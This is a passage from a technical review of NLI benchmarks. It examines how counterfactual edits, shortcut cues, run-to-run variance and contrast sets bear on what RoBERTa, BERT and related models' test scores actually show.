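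To test this, they sorted the SNLI edits of Kaushik and colleagues by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original pairs and 700 edited pairs, and the comparison set had 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns show accuracy on test items with each type of edit.

| Training data | Word swapped | Words inserted | Phrase swapped | Quantity | Negation | Words deleted |
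| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word swaps helped with word swaps but lowered the average score on every other type. Training on insertions lowered the score on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase swaps carried over better to other types, probably because this broad category overlaps with them. The sets are small, and some scores varied by several points between runs.

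Joshi and He also prove a version of the argument for a linear model. Its input has three parts: genuine features that the editors change, genuine features that they leave alone, and a shortcut. The model uses all three when it is trained on unedited data. When the edits are added, it gives zero weight to both the shortcut and the genuine features that the editors left alone, because both stay the same when the label changes.

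Losing the shortcut helps when the shortcut stops working, but losing genuine features hurts. Let m be the share of the genuine signal that lies in the features the editors change, and suppose the genuine features and the shortcut are equally informative in training. Joshi and He conclude that the edits do more harm than good if m is below about 0.77. Their stated assumptions seem to give a lower threshold, since the expected error works out as

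with edits: (1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

without edits: 1/6

and these are equal at m = 0.5. With either threshold, editing a small part of what matters is worse than editing nothing.

Variety should therefore help, and accuracy on MNLI did rise when the training set stayed at 1,400 pairs but included more types of edit. Collecting more edits from the same workers was less useful. The edited data beat unedited data on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 items, which suggests that the workers kept making the same kinds of change. After training on edited rather than unedited data, BERT scored slightly higher on MNLI (60.2% versus 59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower (70.0% versus 73.8%). RoBERTa had more pretraining and could probably learn more from the variety in ordinary pairs.

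Results on film reviews are similar. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to write edits that go beyond swapping a few words, and training on these improved sentiment classifiers on new kinds of text more than training on minimal edits did. The edited reviews still had to be fairly similar to the originals.

The workers' edits also strengthened two old shortcuts. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with negation words were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the originals, and pairs with high word overlap were more often entailments. Models trained on the edited data were 55.7% accurate on MNLI items that have a negation word in the hypothesis but are not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for models trained on unedited data. This probably explains the result Huang and colleagues got with "and false is not true".

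### When does an edit weaken a cue?

Gardner and colleagues, in their 2021 analysis of biased writers, also worked out when local edits remove a word's association with a label. The central case is a word that the edit leaves in place. Suppose there are two labels, and originals containing the word have label 1 with probability q. If an edit changes the label with probability s, whatever the original label was, then among the edited items

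p(1 | word) = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s

With s = ½, the result is ½ for any q, so the word no longer helps predict the label. With s = 1, the result is 1 − q, so the word is as strong a cue as before, but for the other label.

The table below gives the probabilities for a word with q = ⅔. The last column assumes that each original stays in the dataset alongside one edited version.

| Share of edits that change the label | Edited items alone | Originals and edited items together |
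| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| All | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Gardner and colleagues recommend changing the label about half the time, which is the right target if the edited items will form a separate dataset. If the originals stay in, the label should change every time, so that a word kept in both versions appears equally often with the original label and with a different one.

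In a comparison of two contrast sets from 2020, edits to the BoolQ questions changed the label 43% of the time for the typical word, and almost no word in the edited questions still had a detectable association with an answer. Every edit to the IMDb film reviews changed the label, and associations between words and labels were as common in the edited reviews as in the originals.

The calculation assumes that which words an editor changes is independent of whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic for human edits and offer the result as a guideline. The assumption fails badly when an editor adds the same word each time to get the same label. When the grammar adds "may", the new label is always neutral, which creates a cue that barely existed before. A crowd worker who inserts "not" whenever the target is contradiction strengthens an existing cue.

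### Edits made by a language model

Román Jaimes kept each original example and added one version with an edited premise and a different label. This is the balanced case in the last row of the table. In the resulting validation set, "nobody is" appears with the contradiction label half the time instead of always.

Román Jaimes started with an ELECTRA-Small model already trained on SNLI and trained it further in two ways. Naive fine-tuning used only the originals and their edited versions. "Dynamic balanced sampling" mixed those with an equal number of ordinary SNLI items, drawing a new sample of the ordinary items for each of the three training passes.

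| Training | Ordinary SNLI accuracy (%) | Accuracy on originals and edits (%) | Contrast consistency (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Dynamic balanced sampling | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

With balanced sampling, the model got exactly one answer right in 87 of the 468 pairs, down from 170, so it probably relied less on hypothesis-only cues. As training data increased, contrast consistency levelled off at about 81%.

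Román Jaimes attributes the 5.3-point loss under naive fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. A simpler possibility is that ELECTRA-Small learned to answer "neutral" too rarely for SNLI. Only a sixth of the new training set is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI, and the checking models' stricter rule about missing objects turns many neutral items into contradictions. Measuring accuracy separately for each label would show whether this happened.

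The rise in contrast consistency is hard to interpret because the same language model wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions, and both sets target the most common cue phrases. The NLI model may have learned to compare the sentences more carefully, but it may also have learned patterns in the language model's writing or the stricter rule used to label the edits.

*Mitigating Dataset Artifacts in NLI* (2026), a conference paper by researchers at the drinks company Asahi Group, changes the training objective instead. Its model is also ELECTRA-Small, trained on MNLI with a small number of grammar-based edits made with LIT. The objective is minimax, which generally means minimising a model's error on its currently hardest cases rather than its average error. The abstract reports better accuracy on the contrast set and roughly stable accuracy on ordinary items, but gives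 no figures.

A minimax objective could discourage a model from answering neutral whenever it sees "may". As the model starts to use this shortcut, the ordinary MNLI pairs that contain "may" but aren't neutral become harder and gain weight. This only works if the training data contain pairs on which the shortcut fails. MoNLI, for example, has no pairs with two negations, so reweighting it could not teach a model that two negations cancel out.

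### Correcting the answer instead of the model

A model can't learn a new shortcut from edits if it doesn't train on them. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses edits only when the model makes predictions. Suppose a model predicts people's occupations from short biographies and relies partly on gender. A second model rewrites each biography with the gender changed, and the final prediction is a weighted average over the versions. On two text classification tasks with six language models, this method often came close to fine-tuning on data without the shortcut.

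The method needs a shortcut that someone has already identified and that an edit can change without affecting the correct answer. Gender in the biographies meets both conditions, but many NLI cues don't meet the second. "Sleeping" is a cue for contradiction and also part of what the hypothesis claims, so replacing it with "running" may change the correct label.

### A contrast set is no longer a test once a model trains on it

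A low score on a contrast set is informative because the model wasn't trained on that kind of edit. Once the model has been trained on such edits, a high score may only mean that it has learned how the editors assign labels, as RoBERTa-large seems to have done with the word "may".

When Tan and Blanco fine-tuned encoders on the training items of ScoNe and NMoNLI, the half of MoNLI with negation, accuracy exceeded 99% on several of the test sets. That was too high for a useful comparison of methods, so they fine-tuned on SNLI instead. RoBERTa-large then scored 64.4% on ScoNe and 6.0% on NMoNLI. A contrast-set score therefore means little unless the paper also reports whether the model was trained on similar edits.

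To show whether a model has learned the task or a shortcut, the test needs edits of a type that the training data lack, or words familiar from training in places where they don't change the label. Keeping the test items out of the training set, as LIT, ScoNe and Román Jaimes all did, is not enough. Gardner and colleagues suggest using different editing processes for training and test data, so that a model can't benefit from learning one group of editors' habits.

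## What does a high score on the ordinary test set show?

In Li and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-large correctly labelled 90.01% of the matched MNLI development items. This is an estimate of how often the model would be right on new items that similar workers wrote from similar texts under the same instructions. With 9,815 items, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points.

The score is also an average over many kinds of item. If a share wₖ of the items are of kind k, and the model gets a share aₖ of those right, then

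accuracy = Σ wₖ aₖ

A model can fail on a rare kind of test item with little effect on its overall score. When a grammar added "may" to the premise, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 91% to 15%. If 0.58% of the test items were like these edited ones, this failure would lower the score by about 0.44 points, which is less than the margin of error.

To claim that a model can do NLI, a researcher needs to know how it performs on the kinds of items that the test set rarely includes, especially those on which a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a model that understands the two sentences will score high on MNLI, but that a model can also score high without understanding them.

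### One hundred runs of the same model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs used the same pretrained weights and training items, and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the items. Accuracy on the MNLI development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

They then tested all 100 models on HANS, the set built to expose word-matching rules. The table gives the results for the five kinds of item in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but does not follow from it.

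| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest (%) | Average (%) | Highest (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
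| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A model that always followed the overlap rule would score 0% in every row, and guessing would score 50%. Each row covers about 1,000 items, so the random choice of items cannot explain such wide ranges. Every run also got at least 93% of the entailed overlap items right, so the better runs did not simply answer "entailment" less often.

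The MNLI score could hardly have distinguished these models. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.9% of the development items, so their scores could easily differ by half a point by chance even if they had the same underlying accuracy.

The original HANS paper tested one BERT model, which scored 16% on the non-entailed overlap items. The 100 runs averaged 28% on these items and ranged from 5% to 55%, so a single run is a poor guide to how badly BERT does on them. But the failure on passives appeared in every run, so it seems to be a reliable result of fine-tuning this BERT on MNLI.

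Even the best run misclassified a third of the items with swapped subjects and objects, although these are the simplest case and people find them easy.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, in the same models, the runs that did relatively well on the overlap items and the runs that failed badly lie in separate basins of the loss landscape (regions of weights with low training error). McCoy and colleagues had suspected something similar. They thought that many solutions do equally well in training, so small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. They suggest that models with stronger built-in biases, or training data that cover more constructions, would reduce the variation between runs.

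### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same error on data like the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data, and their ordinary test scores give no reason to prefer one over another.

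They repeated the BERT experiment with the larger version and also varied the pretraining. They fine-tuned each of five pretrained copies 20 times, which gave 100 models with matched MNLI accuracies between 83.4% and 84.4%. They then ranked the models on MNLI and on several harder tests. A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on two tests, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means the orders are reversed.

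| Test | Rank correlation with MNLI accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| HANS | 0.07 |
| "And true is true" added to the hypothesis | 0.08 |
| "And false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 0.17 |
| Spelling errors | 0.40 |

Scores on the harder tests barely predicted one another either. HANS scores had correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with scores on the other harder tests, so a good HANS score is little evidence of how well a model handles antonyms or numbers.

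D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which a model has to use a shortcut to get the best possible test score. A structural conflict should make every well-trained model fail in the same way, so the large differences between runs on swapped subjects and objects suggest underspecification. All the runs fail on passives, more likely because they started from the same pretrained weights and saw few examples that would correct them than because of a structural conflict. A model that understood passives would not lose accuracy on MNLI.

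The 0.07 correlation for HANS is less striking than it looks, because all 100 models scored within one point of each other on MNLI, and much of their order within that point was probably luck. Scores in such a narrow range can't correlate strongly with much. A model with 90% accuracy on MNLI could still do better on HANS than one with 70%.

### Better models, same failures

The four models that Li and colleagues tested span a wider range of accuracy on MNLI. The table shows each model's accuracy after training on unedited pairs. Both "all edited" rows show Li and colleagues' overall scores on edited data.

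| Test items | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI, ordinary | 90.97 | 91.78 | 91.86 | 92.83 |
| SNLI, all edited | 46.96 | 47.72 | 47.72 | 46.34 |
| MNLI, ordinary | 84.31 | 86.54 | 88.00 | 90.01 |
| MNLI, all edited | 69.47 | 71.28 | 71.95 | 73.78 |
| MNLI, passives (label stays the same) | 85.41 | 87.12 | 88.84 | 90.99 |
| MNLI, it-clefts (label stays the same) | 83.21 | 84.35 | 85.58 | 85.17 |
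| MNLI, past premise and future hypothesis (label changes) | 41.98 | 41.22 | 35.50 | 41.98 |
| MNLI, "may" in the premise (label changes) | 13.75 | 13.75 | 13.06 | 15.13 |
| MNLI, future premise and past hypothesis (label changes) | 7.69 | 8.60 | 8.14 | 5.43 |

From BERT-base to RoBERTa-large, the error rate on ordinary SNLI items fell by a fifth, from 9.0% to 7.2%, but accuracy on the edited items stayed near 47%. On MNLI, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on ordinary items and 4.3 points on edited ones, so the better models seem to handle edits better on that dataset.

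RoBERTa-large's overall gain over BERT-base on edited MNLI items probably comes from items whose label stayed the same. It beat BERT-base by 5.6 points on passives and 2.0 on it-clefts, which keep the label. On the three label-changing edits, the differences were 0, +1.4 and −2.3 points.

This is hard to confirm because Li and colleagues do not state which edits the overall scores cover, and their scores for the separate edits do not combine to give the overall scores. The 74% on edited MNLI and the 46% on edited SNLI may differ only because the two sets contain different mixes of edits.

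With only four models, chance could also produce the same ranking on both tests one time in 24, even if edited accuracy were unrelated to ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model once per training set, and the 100 BERT runs show how misleading a single run can be. Differences of a few points on one edit could therefore easily be luck. Luck is much less likely to explain why all four models scored only 13–15% on "may", far below their ordinary accuracy.

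### Correlations across clinical-trial systems

The competition on clinical-trial statements, NLI4CT-P, compared more systems. Jullien and colleagues correlated the systems' scores on the 500 original statements with their scores on edited ones. The score for the originals is macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label, then averages the two results. The table adds approximate 95% intervals based on the number of systems.

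| Scores compared | All 25 systems | Ten systems with the highest F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 and faithfulness (label-changing edits) | 0.62 (0.30 to 0.82) | 0.32 (−0.39 to 0.79) |
| F1 and consistency (label-preserving edits) | 0.80 (0.59 to 0.91) | −0.12 (−0.70 to 0.55) |

Across all 25 systems, whose F1 scores range from 0.57 to 0.80, those with higher ordinary scores usually also scored higher on edited statements. An ordinary test score therefore helps predict performance on edited statements when the systems differ enough.

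The correlations may not really change among the top ten, because the confidence intervals there are so wide. The ten F1 scores lie between 0.75 and 0.80, and with 500 statements the margin of error on each is about 0.04, so much of their order could be due to chance. If the change is real, Jullien and colleagues offer several explanations, such as consistency reaching a ceiling or systems being tuned for F1 at its expense.

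The choice of the tenth system alone can reverse the sign of the correlation. Three systems tie for tenth place with an F1 of 0.75. The published −0.12 matches the result of including D-NLP, but including either of the other two instead gives +0.15.

Another reason to be cautious about the 0.62 correlation is that a system can get a high faithfulness score just by preferring the answer "contradiction". One system based on Gemini Pro scored 0.90 for faithfulness but only 0.69 for F1. Preferences like this could weaken the correlation even if systems with better F1 scores were better at noticing edits.

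### Missing data or missing ability?

A low score on edited items can also mislead, because a model may fail either when its training data lacked relevant examples or when it cannot learn the skill. To find out which, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed training the model further on a small number of items from the harder test, then measuring its accuracy on new items from both that test and the ordinary one.

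| Accuracy on the harder test | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises to about the ordinary level | Stays the same | The original training data lacked such items |
| Stays low | Stays the same | This kind of model has trouble learning the skill |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their cues or label frequencies |

Training ESIM, a network older than BERT, on 100 extra examples closed more than 90% of the accuracy gap on the tests that add "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed high, so the original failure came from easily fixed omissions in MNLI. Extra training hardly helped with spelling errors.

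On a test of numerical reasoning, training ESIM on 100 examples closed the whole gap but lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test set. ESIM had probably not learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could correctly label more than 80% of the items. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral.

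The grammar-based edits seem to fit the first row of the table. After training on edited pairs, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on "may" rose from 15% to 99%, while its ordinary MNLI accuracy stayed at 90%, so it can learn to respond to the word. But Liu and colleagues warn that their method reveals little when the harder test strongly favours one label, because the model can learn to predict that label. That applies here because the new label is always neutral. The training also added much more than a small amount of data.

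ScoNe, the negation test, avoids this problem because its labels are balanced. DeBERTa's errors on it disappeared after training on ScoNe's own items, which is good evidence that the model could learn the pattern but had not learned it from its earlier training data. A full test of this kind would also check whether the model's accuracy on ordinary items dropped after the added training.

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a study of inference from tables, reports a trade-off from extra training. When RoBERTa received extra training on 100 to 300 edited examples, its accuracy rose on items whose label the edit had flipped but fell on the original test sets.

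So the networks could probably learn to handle most of the label-changing edits they now get wrong. This matters for building better models, but it does not help someone who relies on a model trained on ordinary MNLI, which still misses the effect of "may".

### A cue that a model could use

Srikanth and Rudinger objected that a hypothesis-only score shows only that a cue is available. To test whether RoBERTa-base relied on such cues after training on SNLI, they chose test items that a weaker model had labelled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or from the words without their full order. These items therefore probably contained a cue. One researcher then rewrote the premise to change the label, and the other labelled the new pair without seeing the intended answer. The table gives RoBERTa-base's accuracy on the 300 edited SNLI items, 50 for each change of label.

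| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

Srikanth and Rudinger describe the results as consistently above 70%, but one was 42%. Neutral hypotheses often add details, and the premise must support all of them before the label becomes entailment. RoBERTa-base may have failed to detect some of that support or relied on the cue for neutral. The 42% is based on only 50 items, so the true figure could be between about 28% and 56%.

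RoBERTa-base still averages 73%, while a simple word-based model given both sentences scored 16%. RoBERTa-base therefore used the premise to override many misleading cues. This rules out the strongest interpretation of the hypothesis-only scores, which is that models trained on SNLI ignore premises.

But the same kind of model did very badly on the grammar-based edits. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SNLI, and its accuracy was 6.0% when they added "may" and 4.5% when they paired a future premise with a past hypothesis. Those edits make the label neutral. On Srikanth and Rudinger's edits that also did this, accuracy was 76% or 78%. Wrong labels can explain only part of such a large difference, and a general bias against predicting "neutral" cannot explain it.

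The size of the edits probably matters more. In one of Srikanth and Rudinger's items, a girl walking an ox through a green field becomes a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, which changes the place, the action and most of the words. Adding "may" inserts one short word that doesn't describe the scene. A model can respond to the content of a premise and still miss a small word that changes what follows from it.

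### Old models and tests designed to fail them

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021), who led the work on SNLI, warns that researchers often make language systems look weaker than they are. One of the main examples is a 2017 attack that added distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages. The best system in the original study scored 39 on one version of the test. By 2019 a newer model had scored 69, yet papers kept citing the attack as evidence about current systems.

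Much of the research on model failures is out of date in this way by the time it is published. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pretrained language models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and half studied only BERT.

This objection applies strongly to the results on label-changing edits, because the largest drops in score come from BERT, RoBERTa and related encoders. Later language models' scores dropped much less on edited logic problems, so RoBERTa's failures don't show how language models in general perform.

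Bowman also objects to test sets made of items that a particular model got wrong. Anyone can build such a set for any model that makes mistakes, and the model will score 0% on it by construction. A careful person could be made to score 0% in the same way, because people often disagree about NLI labels. The absolute score on such a set therefore doesn't measure ability.

This criticism does not apply to most of the label-changing tests. Li and colleagues applied their rules without looking at any model's answers, and the crowd workers of Kaushik and colleagues rewrote SNLI items to fit a new label. It does apply to the reading-comprehension attacks of Welbl and colleagues, which searched for questions on which the model failed. It applies partly to ScoNe, which did not select items by their effect on a model but was designed around an expected weakness. ScoNe's scores measure how a model handles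 that kind of negation, not how often the weakness would cause errors in ordinary text.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that a failure does not prove a lack of knowledge. The argument uses a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies stare longer at an object that seems to float, which shows that they know something about gravity, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

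Removing an obstacle can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim, American Sign Language. He learned some signs but never the grammar.

Firestone mainly discusses image classifiers. Some of them label a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd than it looks because they can only output labels from a fixed list. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they tended to pick the classifiers' labels more often than chance would predict.

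Restricting a model to the NLI labels might also hide what it knows. InstructGPT usually wrote a coherent ending to a story that depended on a negation, but often chose the wrong NLI label when the label depended on one. Similarly, a model that answers "contradiction" after a tense edit may be applying SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene, rather than misunderstanding tense. Adding explicit dates to both sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

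This defence works less well for the encoders on ScoNe. RoBERTa failed only where exactly one negation affected the noun, whereas a problem with the test's format should have lowered its accuracy in every condition. Firestone accepts a similar case as evidence of a real difference between people and machines. In that case, nine image networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same.

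The same distinction applies when a model succeeds. A 90% score on MNLI measures performance, and the model may have reached it by using cues that a person would not use.

### What to report with the score

Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend adding a hypothesis-only analysis and, where possible, results on items written after the model's training data were collected. For an NLI score, a careful report would also include:

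- The data used for training or in the prompt, and whether they included edits like those in the test.
- The number of training runs, with the lowest and highest scores as well as the average.
- Accuracy before and after each type of edit, separately for each new label, with label-preserving edits that use the same words or constructions where possible.
- Contrast consistency, and the score that a model would get by repeating its original answers.
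- The number of items, and how often people who had not seen the new labels agreed with them.

RoBERTa-large, a 2019 encoder far behind the best models of 2026, scored 90.0% on the matched MNLI development set after one round of fine-tuning on unedited pairs. On about 1,000 pairs from that set, its score fell from 90.9% to 15.1% when a grammar added "may" to the premise, and it got both versions right in 8.1% of pairs. The edit changed every correct label, so repeating its original answers would have scored at most 9.1%. The pairs were chosen without regard to any model's answers, but every new label is neutral, and experts accepted only 76% of the changed labels in a small sample that covered several types of edit. The published results do not show how much these scores would vary between runs, or how often the model kept its original answer.
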